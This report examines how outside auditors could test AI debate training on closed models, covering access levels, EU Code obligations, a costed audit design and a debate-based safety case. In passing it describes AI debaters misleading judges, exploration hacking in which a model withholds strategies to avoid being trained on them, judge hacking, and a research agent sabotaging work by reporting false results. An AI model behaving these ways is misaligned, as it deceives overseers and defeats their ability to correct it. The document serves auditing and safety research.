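Researchers define "grey-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on custom data in it, while Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access or as an interface that comes close to it. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether an auditor could train a debater.

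### What evaluators have received

The access that evaluators were publicly known to have received by January 2026 was closest to AL1, but for much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less of access before release, and they found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

Auditors' access to models' reasoning had improved. Charnock and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. OpenAI also gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An auditor could ask for a similar statement about debate training, but it would reflect only the company's own view.

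Government institutes have received more access than most evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of their safeguards, and gave them details such as the scores from the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' reports often leave out how outside testing was done, so it is hard to tell how often evaluators received helpful-only models.

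The record is weakest for log-probabilities and fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 the state of the art partly because companies had offered both before, but the OpenAI examples they cite date from 2023. OpenAI has since restricted log-probabilities and begun to close its fine-tuning service, so an auditor who asks for AL2 in December 2026 is asking for some access that ordinary customers used to have.

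Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have used these methods under private arrangements.

Most of these evaluations looked for dangerous capabilities or, increasingly, for tendencies such as deception. Brundage and colleagues describe METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. That review is a closer precedent for auditing debate training than a capability test, because METR assessed Anthropic's argument as well as its model.

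### The EU Code and providers' terms

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides the strongest formal support for deeper access. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code as a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text.

Companies that sign the Code must give evaluators "adequate access" before release. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. The Code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search.

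The words "as appropriate" leave a company room to argue that an evaluation needs only text. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum the Code requires, that AL2 matches its "state of the art" and that AL3 goes further, but they accept that others may read the Code differently.

A debate audit would also have to address one of the risks the Code covers. Loss of control is the best fit, since the Code's definition includes deception and misalignment with human intent. Harmful manipulation could also fit, because a debater trained to win may learn to mislead people. But the Code doesn't mention debate, and a company could meet its obligations with other tests.

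After release, companies that sign must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. The companies may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms would suit a debate audit well, but each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

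Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A private auditor can't use these powers to demand a model. Even the Commission would learn little about debate training from the finished model alone, so it would also need to request the training records.

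An auditor who buys API access is bound by the provider's standard terms. The auditor should first check whether these restrict automated or adversarial testing, since a debate audit sends thousands of similar prompts and may ask the model to defend false answers. Limits on training other models on outputs don't affect an audit that only collects and scores speeches, but they could prevent the auditor from training an open-weight judge on Claude's arguments. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

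### An audit with public access

Suppose an auditor with no special access wants to test debate on Claude Fable 5.2. The judge is an open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-35B, so the auditor can see its reasoning and log-probabilities.

The auditor needs 200 solutions to programming problems, half of them wrong, and hidden tests to identify the wrong ones. If Claude solves 75 percent of a suitably hard set, 400 problems will produce about 100 wrong solutions. The auditor keeps these and 100 of the correct ones.

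The auditor first compares the critic with the judge, because debate has helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Claude writes one critique of each solution. The judge rates each solution seven times without the critique and seven times with it, and the majority rating in each set is the verdict. The auditor then reads a sample of the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge checked the critic's claims or only repeated them.

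The auditor can then compare debate with consultancy. In debate, the proposer and the critic each give two speeches, while in consultancy the proposer gives two alone, so the speeches take six calls per question in total. The judge again votes seven times on each transcript.

Best-of-N is far more expensive, so the auditor tries it on only 20 problems that Claude sometimes solves. For each problem, Claude writes 16 solutions and 16 critiques of every solution, which takes 16 + 16 × 16 = 272 calls. The judge scores each solution alone and with each critique, using the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The auditor can then calculate how accuracy changes as N increases to about 8.

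| Stage | Calls to Claude | Calls to the judge | Cost of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 200 suitable solutions | 400 | 0 | $45 |
| Compare critic and judge | 200 | 2,800 | $22 |
| Compare debate and consultancy | 1,200 | 2,800 | $134 |
| Best-of-N on 20 problems | 5,440 | 5,440 | $609 |
| Total | 7,240 | 11,040 | $810 |

The costs are based on an assumed 4,000 input tokens per call at $8 per million and 2,000 output tokens per call at $40 per million. Hard problems may need much more reasoning, and with 20,000 output tokens per call, the total would be about $6,000. The judge would add about $66 if it used 6,000 tokens per call at an assumed $1 per million.

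The audit is cheap, but it can miss effects that matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs an effect of about

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

Elasky and colleagues measured gains in macro-F1 on 976 programming problems, with standard errors of about 0.012 to 0.019. With 200 problems, the errors would be √(976/200), or 2.2, times as large. The smallest gain the audit could reliably detect would therefore be between 7 and 12 points. Rescaling their puzzle results from 120 questions to 200 gives a similar range.

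That is enough to detect gains as large as those in the successful pairings. At the upper end of the range, though, this audit would detect the 7.3-point gain under the simpler prompt only about 40 percent of the time. Detecting the gain of about 3 points that remained with a stronger judge would take more than 1,100 problems. The first three stages would then cost about $1,150. Finding that many problems that are difficult enough, have reliable tests and weren't in Claude's training data would be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

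Comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's has similar limits. If exactly one of them is right on a quarter of the 200 solutions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.25/200), or 0.035. The critic would have to be about 10 percentage points more accurate for the auditor to detect the difference reliably, so a null result is a poor reason to end the audit. The auditor can reuse the same critiques with several open-weight judges at almost no cost and choose the judge whose accuracy the critiques could improve most.

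With 20 problems, the best-of-N stage can detect only large changes. If the effect of selection varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 6.7 points and the smallest detectable change is about 19 points. The auditor might notice severe judge hacking but would miss a gradual decline.

Adding a critic from another company would take 200 more calls and make the audit more informative. If Claude approves many of its own wrong solutions but a GPT-6 model finds the errors in them, then the errors could be found, and Claude either missed them or chose not to mention them. An auditor with only public access can't tell which, but one with AL1 access might, because AL1 includes visible reasoning.

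### What a safety case based on debate would require

Even a perfect version of this audit wouldn't show that debate training had made a model honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives the most detailed account of what would. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch concerns a future AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

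The argument has four main claims, and an outsider could check some of them much more easily than others.

| Claim | What an outsider could check | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training brought the debaters close to equilibrium | The proof that efficient debaters can reach one | Training curves, and tests for strategies the debaters never tried |
| Debaters at equilibrium are mostly right | Proofs about the rules of debate, and how often people misjudge trial debates | Whether the model that simulated human judges copied them accurately |
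| The error rate stays low during use | Very little | How often the developer retrains the agent, and whether every copy receives the updates |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Whether the reasoning holds, given the stated limits on the agent | Inspection of those limits and of the agent's logs |

The claim about equilibrium is the hardest to check from outside, mainly because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. A critic might have a good way to expose a certain kind of flaw but never use it. Its reward would level off, just as it would if the critic had no better arguments left, and an outsider couldn't tell the two cases apart by reading its speeches.

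One proposed test is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to use best-of-N sampling on a trusted model to estimate how much the debater should have explored. An auditor could do this sampling with text access but would need the developer's training records for comparison. The sketch says that nobody yet knows how to guarantee enough exploration and that new white-box methods will probably be necessary.

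The claims about errors look easier to test when somebody can check the agent's answers, because an auditor can then sample them. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers contained no errors, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 0.1 percent, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But debate is meant to supervise answers that people can't check directly, and the agent could also make its mistakes only where the judge is unreliable.

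Even a low error rate can be too high if a few bad actions can cause serious harm. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between updates and 0.1 percent are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions before it can retrain the agent. That is acceptable if serious harm takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five. The sketch therefore has the agent work in an offline datacentre that the developer resets after each fixed period of work, perhaps 12 hours. An auditor would have to inspect the datacentre to confirm this, because they can't reliably tell from the model's answers where it runs.

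*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life. Alignment safety cases tend to justify a system only once it exists. This matters for debate because an auditor who arrives a few weeks before release can't obtain some of the evidence if the developer didn't save early versions of the debaters or test the judge during training.

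### Runs that the auditor designs and the developer executes

An auditor who can't train a closed model might persuade its developer to run the experiment. Casper and colleagues describe a version of this idea called a flexible query API, in which the auditor develops a test on mock versions of the model and data, then submits it to run on the real ones.

For debate, an open-weight model could serve as the mock. The auditor would write the rules, prompts and scoring, test the training code on the open model, and send everything to the developer. The developer would train the closed model on its own servers, without releasing the weights, and return the transcripts, rewards and judge's verdicts. It could also let the auditor query the trained debaters through a private API.

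A useful study would repeat DeepMind's comparison of debate training, training with a judge who reads only the solution, and training on correct answers. Three runs of each method would mean nine training runs in total. This would probably take more than 20 business days unless the developer was already set up for debate training.

The auditor can keep the test answers secret, so that the developer can't choose its settings by looking at the test results. Debate training needs only the judge's verdicts, so the developer needs the test questions but not their answers. The comparison with correct answers requires an answer key only for the training questions. Afterwards, the auditor marks the solutions and works out whether the judge stayed accurate.

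The developer still needs some freedom to adjust settings such as the learning rate, since values that work on an open model may fail on a closed one. But with unlimited adjustments, the developer could keep trying until debate looks good. The auditor should therefore agree with the developer in advance on the number of trial runs, and ask for the results of all of them.

This arrangement depends on the developer running what it agreed to run. Auditors can reduce the risk that it doesn't by repeating a few results with the saved versions and by checking that the model they tested matches the one on the market. Brundage and colleagues include that check in AAL-2, but they don't expect an audit at that level to catch a company determined to deceive. An auditor who suspects deliberate deception would need access to the training logs and records of computer use, so that the company couldn't hide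 an unfavourable run.
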